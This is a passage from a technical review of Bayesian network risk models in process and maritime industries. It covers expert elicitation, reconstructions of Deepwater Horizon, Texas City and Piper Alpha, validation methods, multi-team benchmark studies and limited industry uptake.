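Published plant and marine networks rarely come close to this standard. Zhang reviewed how the developers of eight shipping models from 2003 to 2013 obtained their probabilities. Six used no technique to reduce the number of questions for experts. Four asked experts for probabilities directly, and others used verbal terms, a probability scale or comparisons between pairs of possibilities. Zhang mentions no test questions or performance weights.

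Some of these techniques are poorly suited to rare accidents. Zhang prefers a probability scale, which places words beside percentages, because it is simple. But on the scale that Zhang reproduces, the next mark above "(almost) impossible" at 0 is "improbable" at 15 per cent, so it gives an officer little help in expressing a probability of one in a thousand. Paired comparisons avoid numbers, but comparing every pair among 1,024 probabilities would take 523,776 judgements.

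DNV took a more practical approach in its collision and grounding models of the 2000s. It used statistics where it had them, drafted the remaining probabilities, and brought some typical and important ones to a workshop for experts to adjust. This saves a lot of time, but people who see a draft number tend to stay close to it.

Other researchers then reused many of DNV's numbers in a 2012 model of collisions in the Gulf of Finland and a 2013 model of a navigation service. Hänninen and Kujala also used DNV's network to study which variables were most influential. Several shipping papers therefore depend partly on the same few judgements, so agreement between their results adds little evidence that the judgements were right. Mazaheri and colleagues complained in 2016 that most grounding models relied on accident statistics and expert opinion and did not make full use of the available evidence.

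Expert panels tend to be small, and some papers barely describe them. Trucco and colleagues used six experts for their high-speed craft study. Deyab names expert judgement as one source of the pipeline's probabilities but does not say how many experts took part. Zhang chose master mariners and safety managers, which is sensible for collisions, but notes that they have to judge how often other people fail, as well as matters they know from their own work.

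Formal elicitation on the scale of these networks would take a lot of work. In the bee study, ten experts supplied 32 probabilities, after the analysts had reduced the number of states so that the panel could finish in time. The food-security study obtained 48 from five experts. The grounding network of Mazaheri and colleagues has 1,065, about 22 times as many as the food-security study. British government guidance that Drury and colleagues quote acknowledges this burden, and recommends starting with rough estimates and using them to choose which quantities deserve a formal procedure.

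For a BN, that means quickly filling the probability tables with rough estimates, finding which ones change the result most, and asking a tested panel of experts about those. The analyst should vary the rough estimates widely when choosing which to take to the panel. In the pipeline example, a leak term of 0.0001 would have looked unimportant, while one of 0.01 outweighs everything else.

Recording where each number came from takes much less work than running an expert panel. Podofillini, Mkrtchyan and Dang (2014) argue in *Quantification of Bayesian Belief Net Relationships for HRA from Operational Event Analyses* that people are more likely to accept a network if they can see how its developers arrived at the probability tables, especially when the tables rely mainly on expert judgement. If a paper gives each expert's estimates and the rule used to fill the remaining rows, a plant with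 its own failure counts can replace or update the weakest numbers without rebuilding the model.

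## What have Bayesian networks shown about Deepwater Horizon and other past accidents?

Nobody can check most expert estimates for rare accidents, because the accidents seldom happen. Some researchers have therefore applied their models to famous disasters, where investigators have already worked out what failed and in what order. Several conclude that their model could have given a warning.

That claim is easy to make after the event. To judge it, a reader needs to know whether the analyst took the model's structure from the investigation report, whether the prior probabilities existed before the accident, whether the warning signals would have reached someone in time to act, and how often the same signals appeared when nothing went wrong.

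### How the barriers failed at Macondo

On 20 April 2010, the crew of the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon were preparing to seal the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and leave it for later production. Oil and gas rose up the well and exploded on the rig, killing 11 people. The well flowed for 87 days, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's web page *Deepwater Horizon*.

The first barrier was cement. BP's *Deepwater Horizon Accident Investigation Report* (2010), an internal inquiry by the well's operator, explains that the crew had pumped in a light cement foamed with nitrogen the day before to fill the gap between the rock and the casing, the steel pipe that lines the well. BP's investigators thought the nitrogen had probably separated from the cement and let oil and gas into the gap. To get inside the casing, the oil and gas also had to pass more cement at the bottom and a device meant to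 stop backflow, so both must have failed too.

The crew then did a negative-pressure test, lowering the pressure inside the well and watching for signs that oil and gas were pushing in. Repeated tests indicated that the cement had failed, according to an interim report by the National Academies, but the crew carried on. The presidential commission on the spill found that no regulation required such a test or specified how to do it (quoted in Legal Planet's *Plenty of blame to go around*, 2011). BP engineers visiting the rig that day later questioned the crew's reading of the results. BP's onshore staff said they would have insisted on more testing if anyone had asked them, Energy Voice reported.

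The next barrier was detecting the influx. In BP's reconstruction, flow into the well starts at 20:52, nearly an hour before the explosion at 21:49. The rig's instruments recorded several signs of it, including a rise in pressure while the pumps were off, but the crew did not recognise them in time. When the flow reached the rig, the crew sent it to a separator that vented gas over the deck, instead of diverting it overboard. The last barrier was the blowout preventer, whose emergency functions did not seal the well after the explosions.

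The commission named failures at each of these stages as immediate causes. It identified the root cause as poor management by BP, the cementing contractor Halliburton and the rig's owner Transocean (Moritis, 2011, *Several immediate causes contributed to Macondo blowout*).

These barriers were not independent. According to the National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012), some of the foamed cement may have ended up at the bottom of the casing by mistake. It would have been weaker there than ordinary cement, and the pressure test used to check the barriers could have crushed it. One batch of cement may therefore have weakened two barriers. A crew that had accepted the test result also had less reason to expect oil and gas in the well an hour or two later. An event tree that multiplied average failure probabilities would leave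 out these links.

### Networks applied to the blowout

*Application of dynamic risk analysis in offshore drilling processes* (B, George and colleagues, 2020) used a BN to represent how a kick can develop. It updated the barriers' failure probabilities over time to see how their deterioration changed the probabilities of the kick's possible consequences, and demonstrated the method on Macondo.

A small illustrative network shows how evidence can change such a forecast. Suppose that the cement fails in 5 per cent of wells. If it does and the crew carry on, they miss the influx with probability 0.10, and the blowout preventer then fails with probability 0.05. Before any test, the probability of a blowout is 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.00025, or one in 4,000 wells. A pressure test gives a bad result in 90 per cent of wells with failed cement, but also in 5 per cent of wells with sound cement. After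 a bad result, the probability that the cement has failed is

0.05 × 0.90 / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 0.49

If the crew ignore the result, the probability of a blowout is 0.49 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.0024, or about one in 410. Roughly half of all bad results are false alarms, but the crew should still stop because another test costs far less than a blowout.

Hindsight can easily distort the 5 per cent chance that sound cement gives a bad result. An analyst who knows that the cement at Macondo failed may enter 0.5 per cent instead. The probability of failed cement then rises from 0.49 to 0.90, and the crew's decision looks far more reckless. Two bad results would raise the original 0.49 to 0.94 if the tests were independent, but trapped fluid or a blocked line could give the same misleading reading each time. The network needs a node for that possibility, with arrows to both test results.

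Kicks can happen at any well, so the general structure of a kick model need not come from the Macondo accident. But the order in which the barriers failed at Macondo had been public for years when *Application of Dynamic Risk Analysis in Offshore Drilling Processes* appeared, and an analyst who knows that order can easily choose the scenarios that matter.

The probabilities count as a forecast only if the analyst could have set them before the accident on 20 April 2010. This condition is hardest to meet for the blowout preventer. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Deepwater Horizon Blowout Preventer Failure Analysis Report* lists DNV's forensic examination of the preventer, dated March 2011, among earlier reports. An analyst who raises the preventer's failure probability because of faults that DNV found is using information that the crew did not have. Maintenance records from before the accident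 would be a fair source.

However, the most important signals were available in time. The crew had the test results before the influx began, and engineers who could have interpreted them were on the rig. The false-alarm rate is harder to establish because, without a required test or a standard procedure, companies had no consistent record of how often tests on sound wells gave results like Macondo's.

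*Dynamic Risk Assessment of Well Control System* also demonstrates its method on Macondo, but uses a bow-tie whose failure probabilities change as precursors accumulate. It aims to support safety decisions during drilling. The blowout preventer network by Cai and colleagues covers only the last barrier, so it cannot show whether the earlier signals would have been enough. A more convincing test of either kind of model would use records from many wells, including those where a bad pressure test had a harmless cause.

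### Texas City and an event tree with 190 outcomes

The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005 happened while operators were restarting a distillation tower. They fed liquid into it for three hours without letting any out. The tower overfilled, its relief valves opened, and flammable liquid erupted from the stack of a blowdown drum, a vessel that collected discharges from the unit. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the CSB's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007).

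Kalantarnia (2009), in *Dynamic Risk Assessment Using Accident Precursor Data and Bayesian Theory*, reconstructed the BP Texas City refinery accident with an event tree and used the beta-binomial rule to update each barrier's failure probability. Although the method is Bayesian, the model is not a BN. The tree starts with too much feed entering the tower and has 190 possible outcomes, each a process upset, a shutdown or a release. Kalantarnia, Khan and Hawboldt (2010) published the work as *Modelling of BP Texas City refinery accident using dynamic risk assessment approach*.

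Kalantarnia took the scenario from the accident reports, so hindsight shaped the structure. Hindsight is less of a concern for the priors, but they are not very specific to the refinery. Kalantarnia attributes them to plant data and expert feedback, yet the values for excess feed, the high-level alarm and the emergency shutdown valve are identical to those used elsewhere in the thesis for excess flow, an alarm and a shutdown valve on an offshore compressor.

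The precursor data are real and include six releases and two fires between 1994 and 2004, which Kalantarnia collected from the CSB's report. Adding these and the records of shutdowns raised the estimated risk of a release from $2,590 to $96,600 a year. Kalantarnia concluded that the accident "was predictable" and that the method might have helped prevent it.

Even after the 37-fold increase, the model put the probability of a release at just under 1 per cent a year ($96,600 divided by the $10 million at which Kalantarnia valued every release). A trend line fitted to the results gave 0.9 per cent for 2005, the year of the explosion. But the unit had just had eight releases or fires in 11 years, or 0.73 a year, so anyone who had counted the incidents would have expected another release soon. That rate is about 75 times the model's final estimate, and the model's annual probabilities for those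 11 years add up to only 0.06 releases.

The estimate is low partly because the tree multiplies the failure probabilities of many barriers as though they were independent, and partly because it covers only the overfilling of one tower, while the incidents came from all over the unit. Only one of the eight clearly began at the tower that overflowed in 2005. At least six involved the blowdown drum or its stack, which had no flare to burn off escaping vapour. That shared weakness was the clearest pattern in the data, and a model with a node for the blowdown system could have represented it.

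The upward trend may also be too steep, as with the mixing tank, because Kalantarnia had no figures for process upsets that went no further and so lacked many of the occasions on which barriers had worked. Kalantarnia expected more near-miss data to make the trend steeper, but records of upsets that the barriers had stopped could equally have made it flatter.

The loss was about $1.5 billion, 150 times the value in the model. All 15 victims were working in or near trailers close to the unit, and none was needed for the start-up. The event tree includes barriers against a release but not who would be nearby. Moving the trailers would not have changed the tree's release probability, but it would have saved most or all of those lives.

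### How often did the same signals appear at Texas City?

CSB investigators examined computer records of 19 start-ups of the unit from April 2000 to the day of the explosion. Unlike the Macondo evidence, these records can be used to estimate false alarms. The tower was 170 feet tall, but its level transmitter could measure only a five-foot band near the bottom. In 15 of the 19 start-ups, the liquid rose above this band, and the operators no longer knew how much was in the tower.

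The table leaves out the start-up that ended in the explosion. All three signals appeared during that start-up. If a given signal always appears before such an explosion, seeing it multiplies the odds of an explosion by 18 divided by the number in the middle column.

| Signal | Earlier start-ups with the signal, out of 18 | Increase in the odds of an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Liquid above the transmitter's range | 14 | 1.3 times |
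| Pressure above its alarm limit | 13 | 1.4 times |
| Liquid above the transmitter's range for over an hour | 7 | 2.6 times |

A supervisor could not have known from any of these signals that this start-up was much more dangerous than the others. If the prior probability of an explosion were one in 10,000, even the best of the three signals would raise it to only about one in 3,900. A BN that gave a far higher probability from the same signals would have been raising false alarms for years.

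But the signals were strong evidence of a lasting problem. Only one of the 19 start-ups kept both the level and the pressure within their limits, and nobody investigated any of the other 18 before the explosion. In at least two of the start-ups from 2003 onwards, the pressure had probably already opened the relief valves and sent vapour to the blowdown drum. Operators deliberately ran the tower too full because too low a level could damage the furnace, and they did not know the danger of overfilling it. A manager who saw the whole record would have had good reason to change the equipment and the procedure, even without knowing which start-up would go wrong.

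Updating Kalantarnia's tree with this record would have changed it little. Its prior for failure of the level transmitter has a mean of 0.01 and carries as much weight as about 1,100 observed demands. Counting the 14 earlier start-ups as transmitter failures would raise the failure probability only to 25/1118, or 0.022, even though the transmitter had failed to show the level in most start-ups. The transmitter was often working as designed, but the operators were running the tower outside the range it could measure.

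On the day of the accident, comparing the flow into the tower with the flow out would have provided the most useful evidence. A tower that takes in liquid for three hours and releases none must be filling up, whatever its level reading. The start-up procedure did not require the operator to make this calculation. An online risk model could have done it automatically, as could a much simpler alarm.

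Managers could have found the deviations in the computer records, but engineers and supervisors told the CSB that they were unaware of them. Tombs (1990), writing about Piper Alpha, drew on the sociologist Barry Turner's argument that disasters happen when people with the power to act do not get relevant information in time and in a form they can use. By that standard, a reconstruction should count a signal as available only if it would have reached someone who could act on it.

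### Piper Alpha and the decisions behind the failures

The fire on the North Sea platform Piper Alpha in July 1988 killed 167 people. It probably began when the night shift started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas condensate, a light and highly flammable liquid, leaked from the gap and exploded.

Paté‐Cornell (1993), in *Learning from the Piper Alpha Accident*, analysed the disaster well before BNs were common in offshore work. She first set out the accident as a sequence of basic events, as in an ordinary risk analysis. She then identified the decisions and actions that had influenced each event, and traced these to the organisation's structure, procedures and culture. For example, this method traces the leak to the decision to start a pump, and that decision to how shifts exchanged information about unfinished work. Most of the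 errors and questionable decisions had organisational roots.

Risk_OMT later used similar layers and connected them with conditional probabilities. Paté‐Cornell's first analysis showed where a company might intervene without using such probabilities. A companion paper, *Risk analysis and risk management for offshore platforms*, listed possible measures, from redundant equipment to changes in maintenance procedures, and then developed an explicit probabilistic model.

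*Human and Organizational Error in Operations of Marine Systems* (1993) went further and turned the Piper Alpha accident into a general model. It started with influence diagrams of the events that led to the first explosion, then removed the details peculiar to Piper Alpha and kept the main causes. The result was a template for work with high-pressure gas, which analysts could use to compare possible improvements. This reduces the problem of hindsight, because the template doesn't have to reproduce one specific accident. But with only one accident to study, deciding which details were peculiar to it is still largely a matter of judgement.

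Paté‐Cornell called the work a post-mortem, so it would be unfair to criticize it for using the accident's own structure. Official investigators had already gathered much evidence. The public inquiry sat for 180 days and published its report in November 1990, according to Engineers Ireland's *Piper Alpha what have we learned*. Priors are an issue for the later probabilistic model but not for the causal analysis. Some people on the platform knew the safety valve was missing before the pump started, but those who started it did not, so this signal existed but fails Turner's test.

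The hardest question is how often a network would raise false alarms. Poor handovers and pressure to keep producing are probably common on platforms that never burn, and an account of one fire cannot show how common. Halim's study of 137 offshore fires depends less on the details of any one accident, but it doesn't include platforms that had similar management and no fire. The ship collision reports have the same gap.

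### Uses for a model that could not have given a warning

A reconstruction can still be a good test of what a model leaves out, because investigators know one path to disaster in detail and an analyst can check whether the model includes it. The Texas City tree, for example, does not include trailers. A blowout model that treats cement barriers as independent cannot represent one bad batch of cement weakening two of them. An engineer who finds such a gap can look for it in models of other sites, where no accident has yet exposed it.

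Analysts who already know how an accident happened can choose a structure and inputs that make it look likely, so a high probability is weak evidence that the model is sound. If the model still gives a low probability, as Kalantarnia's did for a type of event that had already happened eight times, its structure or its numbers are wrong.

Researchers could make these exercises much more demanding with little extra work. One team could collect documents dated before the accident, mix them with similar records from sites that had no accident, and remove the names. A second team would build a model and rank the sites by risk without knowing which one had the accident. For Texas City, the material would include the 18 earlier start-ups and the eight incidents, plus the same kinds of records from other refineries. The second team would have to judge whether overfilling a tower during start-up was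 a warning sign or just common practice.

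## Do the published models predict accidents?

Reconstructing a disaster can expose a gap in a model, but a company that uses the model to set priorities needs to know whether it works for future accidents. Validation means testing whether a model represents its subject well enough for its intended use. Goerlandt, Khakzad and Reniers (2017), in *Validity and validation of safety-related quantitative risk analysis*, note that several industries rely on quantitative risk analysis, but there is much less academic research on whether it is valid.

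Analysts can uncover mistakes in a Bayesian network by checking whether its outputs respond sensibly to its inputs, or by asking experts whether it looks right. They can also use it to classify past cases that were not used to build it, which can show whether it distinguishes dangerous situations from safe ones. Only comparing its forecasts with later accident rates directly tests whether accidents happen as often as it predicts.

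Shipping researchers mostly check their models' outputs. Tecklenburg and Sill Torres (2025), in *Validation of Human Centred Bayesian Networks*, cite a review by Animah of 115 journal papers from 2000 to 2022 that used Bayesian networks. Only 76 of the papers included any validation, usually by a single method, and 55 used sensitivity analysis.

### How a wrong model passes the three axioms

Cai and colleagues checked their blowout preventer network against three axioms, and *Validation of risk analysis for ship collision in narrow waters* (2021) also uses three axioms to validate its results. In their usual form, the axioms are:

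1. A small increase in the probability of a cause should increase the probability of its effect, and a small decrease should lower it.
2. The size of the effect should be consistent with the size of the change.
3. Changing several causes together should have more effect than changing only some of them.

These are easy to satisfy. If a root node is in its bad state with probability p, the probability of an accident is

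P(accident) = P(accident | good) + p × [P(accident | bad) − P(accident | good)]

The probability of an accident is linear in p, so doubling a change in p doubles its effect. If the bad state makes an accident more likely, raising p raises that probability. The network therefore satisfies the first two axioms. It also satisfies the third if each cause makes an accident more likely whatever the state of the others.

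In an illustrative model of ship groundings, officers are tired on 10 per cent of voyages and charts are poor on 10 per cent, independently. The true probability of grounding is 0.0001 with neither problem, 0.001 with tired officers alone, 0.0002 with poor charts alone and 0.002 with both. An analyst mistakenly enters 0.01, 0.02, 0.10 and 0.20 for these four cases, in the same order.

| Change | True grounding probability | Wrong model |
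|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00021 | 0.021 |
| Fatigue twice as common | 0.00031 | 0.023 |
| Poor charts twice as common | 0.00023 | 0.031 |
| Both twice as common | 0.00034 | 0.034 |

The wrong model passes all three axioms, yet it overestimates the risk a hundredfold and would lead a ship owner to replace charts when giving officers more rest would prevent more groundings. Checking the axioms can reveal a simpler mistake, such as entering the probabilities for tired and rested officers in the wrong rows. It can also make a correct model look wrong. If officers miss more when they are bored as well as when they are overworked, extra work can lower the risk, and an analyst who expects it always to raise the risk would mistake this for an error.

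Sensitivity analysis has the same limitation. In this example it would rank poor charts first, because the model does. The size of the changes made to the probabilities also matters. Tecklenburg and Sill Torres describe a test that raises and lowers probabilities by 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15. These steps suit fairly common conditions, but the petrol tank's inlet valve has only a 0.003 probability of sticking during a filling. Adding 0.05 makes that failure almost 18 times as likely, and subtracting 0.05 would give a negative probability.

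### An hour with a captain

Pitchforth and Mengersen proposed a broader framework in 2013, with seven types of validity. As Tecklenburg and Sill Torres summarise it, the analyst should examine how the network was developed, its structure, the states of its variables, its probabilities and its results.

| Type | What the analyst asks |
|---|---|
| Nomological | Does the network fit with published networks? |
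| Face | Do its structure, states and probabilities agree with experts and the literature? |
| Content | Does it include all the factors and relationships in the literature? |
| Concurrent | Does it, or part of it, behave like an existing network? |
| Convergent | How similar is it to other networks? |
| Discriminant | How does it differ from other networks? |
| Predictive | Do its behaviour and output match the real system? |

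Most of these questions test whether the network agrees with what experts and other modellers already believe. Tecklenburg and Sill Torres include an expert interview among the ways to establish even predictive validity, which sounds more demanding.

Researchers tried four such methods on a network for a ship's anchor cutting the power cable of an offshore wind farm. Interviews, which took about an hour each, were the most useful. In the original scenario, a drifting ship dropped its anchor to stop itself. A former captain said this was unrealistic, so the researchers changed the cause to an unsecured anchor that falls by accident. A specialist in probabilistic models suggested adding weather, because other ships are less likely to notice the problem in poor visibility. Such interviews can reveal a missing factor or an implausible scenario, but neither expert could know how often anchors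 cut cables.

Next came a sensitivity test and a test that set selected variables to their best and worst states. The fourth method used a past accident. In October 2023, the container ship NewNew Polar Bear dragged its anchor across the Baltic seabed and damaged a gas pipeline and two telecommunications cables. Before any evidence, the network gave a 99 per cent probability that the cable would stay intact. With details of the accident entered, it gave 55 per cent for a cut and 35 per cent for lesser damage. But one of those details was that the anchor had hit the cable. The test therefore shows only that the network expects damage after a hit, and leaves the probability of a hit untested. (The season entered was spring, although the accident happened in October.)

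*The Development of a Bayesian Network Framework with Model Validation* (Vojković, Kuzmanić Skelin and colleagues, 2021) lists the sources for 29 variables in a network for groundings in Croatian waters. Twelve of the variables draw wholly or partly on DNV's 2003 network, so agreement with other shipping models that reuse DNV's numbers would add little support for this one. Eight rely on experts alone, and another eight use official statistics that cover the time, weather and visibility of accidents but leave out safe voyages.

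Vojković and colleagues validated their network by forward prediction and backward diagnosis. Both methods use the same probability tables, so neither can reveal an error in those tables unless the analyst compares the results with evidence that was not used to build them.

Goerlandt and colleagues describe checking a risk analysis in practice by comparing it with operating experience, comparing it with a parallel analysis, and having technical experts review it. *Validation of Dynamic Risk Analysis Supporting Integrated Operations Across Systems* (2019) applies all three checks to the "risk barometer", an offshore method that is not a Bayesian network. The parallel analysis uses a different method, but both methods estimate risk from weighted sums of indicators, so their agreement is weak evidence that the barometer is valid.

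### Testing on cases held back

Holding some cases back gives a stronger test because the model has not been fitted to them. The Zhejiang collision network, for example, had 10 collisions held back for testing. Ten cases are too few for a precise estimate of accuracy. If a model classified nine correctly, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true success rate would run from about 55 to nearly 100 per cent. A test set of only collisions also cannot show how often the model would raise a false alarm on a safe voyage.

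Adding safe voyages solves that problem, but the proportion of safe voyages in the test affects how accurate the model's warnings appear. Suppose a model correctly flags 90 per cent of voyages that end in a grounding and wrongly flags 10 per cent of safe ones. In a test with equal numbers of each, 90 per cent of its warnings are correct. If one real voyage in 10,000 ends in a grounding, 100,000 voyages include 10 groundings, of which the model flags nine. It also flags 9,999 safe voyages, so only about one warning in 1,100 is correct.

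A balanced test of this kind could show that the grounding model wrongly treats poor charts as more dangerous than fatigue. It could not show that the model's probabilities were 100 times too high, because the researchers would have chosen the proportion of groundings in the test.

### How many years without an accident?

To test the probabilities, researchers have to count accidents over a known period of operation. A unit-year is one plant or ship operating for one year. If accidents happen at a constant rate λ per unit-year, the probability of none in T unit-years is exp(−λT). The 95 per cent upper bound on λ after an accident-free period is the rate at which this probability falls to 0.05:

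exp(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = 3.0 / T

Establishing an upper bound of 0.0001 accidents per unit per year therefore requires about 30,000 unit-years without an accident. A hundred similar platforms would take 300 years to accumulate that much experience, and few would stay similar for that long.

An accident-free record at a single plant is almost no evidence that a forecast is right. *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball* (Rae, Alexander and McDermid, 2014) gives the example of a plant that operates for 40 years, with a forecast of one accident in a million years. The plant has a 99.996 per cent chance of avoiding an accident if the forecast is right, and still has a 96 per cent chance if the true rate is 1,000 times as high. An accident would be much stronger evidence that the forecast was wrong.

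Forecasts for more frequent events are easier to test, especially if researchers combine many sites. Suppose a model predicts 0.052 collisions a year at each of 100 independent ship crossings, or 26 collisions in five years. If the model is right, there is a roughly 95 per cent chance that the actual number will be between about 16 and 36. A count of 52 would show that the model was seriously wrong. Researchers could also compare crossings with high and low forecasts, because errors at individual sites can cancel out and leave the total correct.

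Some plant accidents are also frequent enough to test a forecast. JPT's *Quantitative Risk Assessments*, an article in the Society of Petroleum Engineers' magazine, puts fires and explosions at about one per refinery every 10 years, orders of magnitude above the intended level. The article compares experience with a target rather than with a BN forecast, but at that rate 30 refineries could provide about 30 events in a decade.

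Rae and colleagues searched for evidence on QRA in general and found very little for or against its users' claims. A few studies had compared estimates with outcomes, but these covered frequent events, usually failures within a larger system. Rae and colleagues cite reliability updates by the US nuclear regulator and a risk assessment of the space shuttle as examples. The nuclear studies used the observed outcomes as inputs to larger risk calculations, so they were not independent tests of those calculations.

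The comparisons by Friis-Hansen, Mazaheri and colleagues, and Kalantarnia used older accident data or sources that had supplied the model's own inputs. None used accidents that happened afterwards, so they do not establish that the models predict accident rates.

Analysts can easily compare a model's calculated frequencies with known ones without waiting for new accidents. Rae and colleagues count a calculated frequency far below the known one as a flaw that makes an assessment invalid. Kalantarnia's Texas City model would fail this check because it gave a release rate about 1/75 of the recorded one.

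### Seven teams and one ammonia store

A BN could be inaccurate and still be better than a conventional fault tree or event tree. The accuracy of those methods is also in doubt, because different teams can get very different results for the same plant.

The European ASSURANCE project tested this between 1998 and 2001. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes how seven experienced teams analysed an ammonia store with tanks, pipelines and loading points for ships and trucks. The teams received the same documents, visited the site and agreed on common scenarios, but used their own methods. The table gives the teams' lowest and highest frequency estimates for some scenarios. Its last column compares the longest and shortest distances the teams expected a dangerous concentration of ammonia to spread.

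| Event | Lowest frequency per year | Highest frequency per year | Ratio of frequencies | Ratio of distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck's loading arm breaks or disconnects | 0.00000015 | 0.0021 | 14,000 | 3 |
| Truck's tank ruptures | 0.0000000015 | 0.0000047 | 3,100 | 7 |
| Ship's tank ruptures | 0.00000023 | 0.000057 | 250 | 154 |
| Refrigerated storage tank ruptures | 0.00000001 | 0.000001 | 100 | 19 |
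| Refrigerated 10-inch pipe ruptures | 0.0000008 | 0.0000046 | 6 | 43 |

The teams' results differed partly because they had not analysed quite the same thing. They assumed lengths from 10 to 1,000 metres for one feed pipeline, and only some allowed for equipment that operated part of the time. They also chose different failure databases, or different numbers from the same database, and included different causes of failure. A more precise task description would have removed some of these differences. But in real work analysts make many of these choices themselves, and a client who hires one team sees only one set of results.

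Earlier exercises had found similar problems. *ASSURANCE* (Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou, 2000) describes a study from 1988 to 1990 in which 11 European teams got very different results. The study could not trace the causes in enough detail. *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development* (Poucet, 1991) reviews four more exercises, including one on common-cause failure and one on human reliability. According to Lauridsen and colleagues, each team's error range in an early exercise on system reliability was much narrower than the spread of results across teams. The teams had therefore underestimated how much their answers depended on their own choices.

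Rae and colleagues conclude from such exercises that QRA is not accurate enough to justify decisions based on its total risk figure. They argue that a method cannot be accurate if competent users get widely different answers to the same question. One team may still be right, but a client cannot tell which from the spread of answers. Small errors can matter too. If the limit for a dangerous aircraft fault is one in a million flight hours and the estimate is 0.8 in a million, the aircraft exceeds the limit if the estimate is too low by more than 0.2 in a million.

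BNs would probably have many of the same problems. The length of a pipe, the choice of database and the list of failure causes affect a BN as much as a tree. A BN can show the uncertainty in these inputs, but its developers also have to choose which working conditions to include and how to fill in the CPTs. To compare the methods fairly, several teams could analyse the same plant with the same data, some using BNs and others using trees. If the BN teams' results agreed more closely, that would show that BNs are more consistent, though not necessarily more accurate.

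### Is a good ranking enough?

Supporters of QRA can reply that managers mainly need to know which risks to deal with first, and ASSURANCE offers some evidence for this view. Six of the seven teams estimated frequencies, and all six ranked the rupture of a truck's tank among the least probable events. Four of them gave the highest frequency to a failure of the ship's unloading arm. The seventh team counted the barriers against each event without estimating how reliable they were, and ranked the tank rupture among the most probable events.

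Agreement on these rankings doesn't show that they are right, since the teams used similar kinds of generic data. It is also easier to rank events whose frequencies differ by a factor of thousands than to choose between two safety measures with similar benefits. If every probability in a model is too high by the same factor, the ranking of measures by risk reduction will still be correct, but the errors in the inaccurate grounding model reversed the ranking. Even with a correct ranking, judging whether the best measure is worth its cost requires knowing how many accidents it would prevent.

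Rae and colleagues separate the claim that QRA gives accurate numbers from the claim that it improves safety more than similar work without numbers. They consider the second claim plausible but untested. Apostolakis defended QRA in 2004 by arguing that it helps people set priorities, combine knowledge from different fields and identify where they need more information. Several teams could get different risk estimates for the same plant and each still learn something useful about it.

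An experiment could test this by giving comparable teams the same plant, budget and time. Some teams would use BNs, some would use bow-ties and others would use no probabilities. Independent assessors who didn't know which method each team had used could then judge which teams found more real weaknesses and recommended better measures. Rae and colleagues cite a proposal to count the distinct causal chains an analysis identifies. A count alone would reward long lists, so the assessors would also need to check whether the chains were realistic and important.

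A field trial could test whether a BN ranks safety measures correctly. Suppose a BN predicts that reducing time pressure will cut minor offshore leaks by half, while better documentation will cut them by a tenth. Researchers could randomly assign 100 similar installations to each measure, choosing installations that average one minor leak every two years. Over two years, the model would predict about 50 leaks in the first group and 90 in the second, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce. The trial would not show whether the measures had the same effect on major accidents as on minor leaks, because major accidents also depend on the barriers that act after a leak.

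## Why does industry practice still rely mainly on trees, bow-ties and simpler methods?

Researchers have written about BNs far more often than companies have reported using them. Zerrouki, Estrada-Lugo and colleagues (2019), in *Applications of Bayesian networks in Chemical and Process Industries*, counted 160 journal articles on the subject between 2006 and 2018. The annual number rose steeply after 2012 and was highest in 2018.

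A few university groups wrote a large share of these articles. About 60 of Canada's 70 articles came from one group at Memorial University of Newfoundland, where Khakzad Rostami wrote his thesis, and one group at Delft wrote all 26 Dutch articles. Zerrouki and colleagues attribute Canada's lead to its oil and gas industry, but it could equally reflect the interests of a few productive researchers. The review counted articles and did not cover whether any plant used the models.

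### Who uses them?

Most of the process-industry networks described so far are academic case studies, in which researchers model a real or invented plant and nobody has to act on the result. A one-off study goes further by involving a company that has a decision to make. In routine use, staff run the model repeatedly as part of their normal work.

Several one-off studies have been documented. In 1999, DNV built a BN for the oil company Elf, which wanted to protect a North Sea platform against explosions. According to Næss and Hanea, DNV used it to compare 40 combinations of better gas detection, changes to ventilation and stronger blast walls, and identified the most cost-effective ways to reach a tolerable risk. DNV later completed pipeline projects for Kuwait Oil Company and Zakum Development Company. Gerbec and Kontić used a BN to choose safety indicators for unloading methanol at the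 port of Koper in Slovenia. They found the approach suitable for industry, but warned that analysts must set the conditional probabilities in a transparent and trustworthy way.

Routine use is much harder to find. IALA's *IWRAP Theory*, the manual for the waterway program IWRAP, has a section on BNs, but users can use the default causation factors instead. BNs were "still rare" in DNV's risk services in 2013, although an internal project a few years earlier had concluded that they were the future of risk analysis. DNV's use of them had grown in the early to mid-2000s and then faded, shortly before the number of academic articles began to rise sharply. Ahmed, a safety assessor at the British nuclear company Sellafield Ltd, still called BNs "an emerging technique" in *Quantified Risk and Uncertainty Analysis* (2017).

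Companies seldom publish their risk analyses, so BNs may be used more often than the documented cases show. Næss and Hanea could not establish whether DNV's competitors used BNs widely, and they kept the name of the Elf platform confidential. Even so, DNV sells risk analyses around the world, and it would probably not have found BNs rare if most operators relied on them.

### Electronic charts and the IMO

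The clearest regulatory use of BNs is in shipping. When IMO considers a new safety rule, its member states can submit a Formal Safety Assessment (FSA), which has five steps: identify the hazards, analyse the risks, list possible measures, compare their costs and benefits, and make recommendations. IMO's *Formal Safety Assessment* traces the process partly to the Piper Alpha disaster. Britain proposed FSA in 1993 and IMO approved guidelines in 2002, according to *Proposals for increasing the visibility of Formal Safety Assessment at IMO* (2026) by IACS, the international association of ship-classification societies.

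An FSA can use BNs, trees or other techniques to analyse risks. Germany and IACS's *Revisions to the FSA Guidelines* (2024) proposed a paragraph to correct the common misconception that FSA is itself a risk assessment technique. IACS lists about two dozen studies submitted to IMO but does not say which techniques they used. DNV used BNs in at least two of them.

The first of these dealt with navigation on large passenger ships. DNV chose a BN because cruise ships had had too few accidents to estimate risk from statistics alone. One of the measures it assessed was the Electronic Chart Display and Information System (ECDIS), which continuously shows a ship's position on a digital chart. DNV estimated its cost at only $2,000 per life saved.

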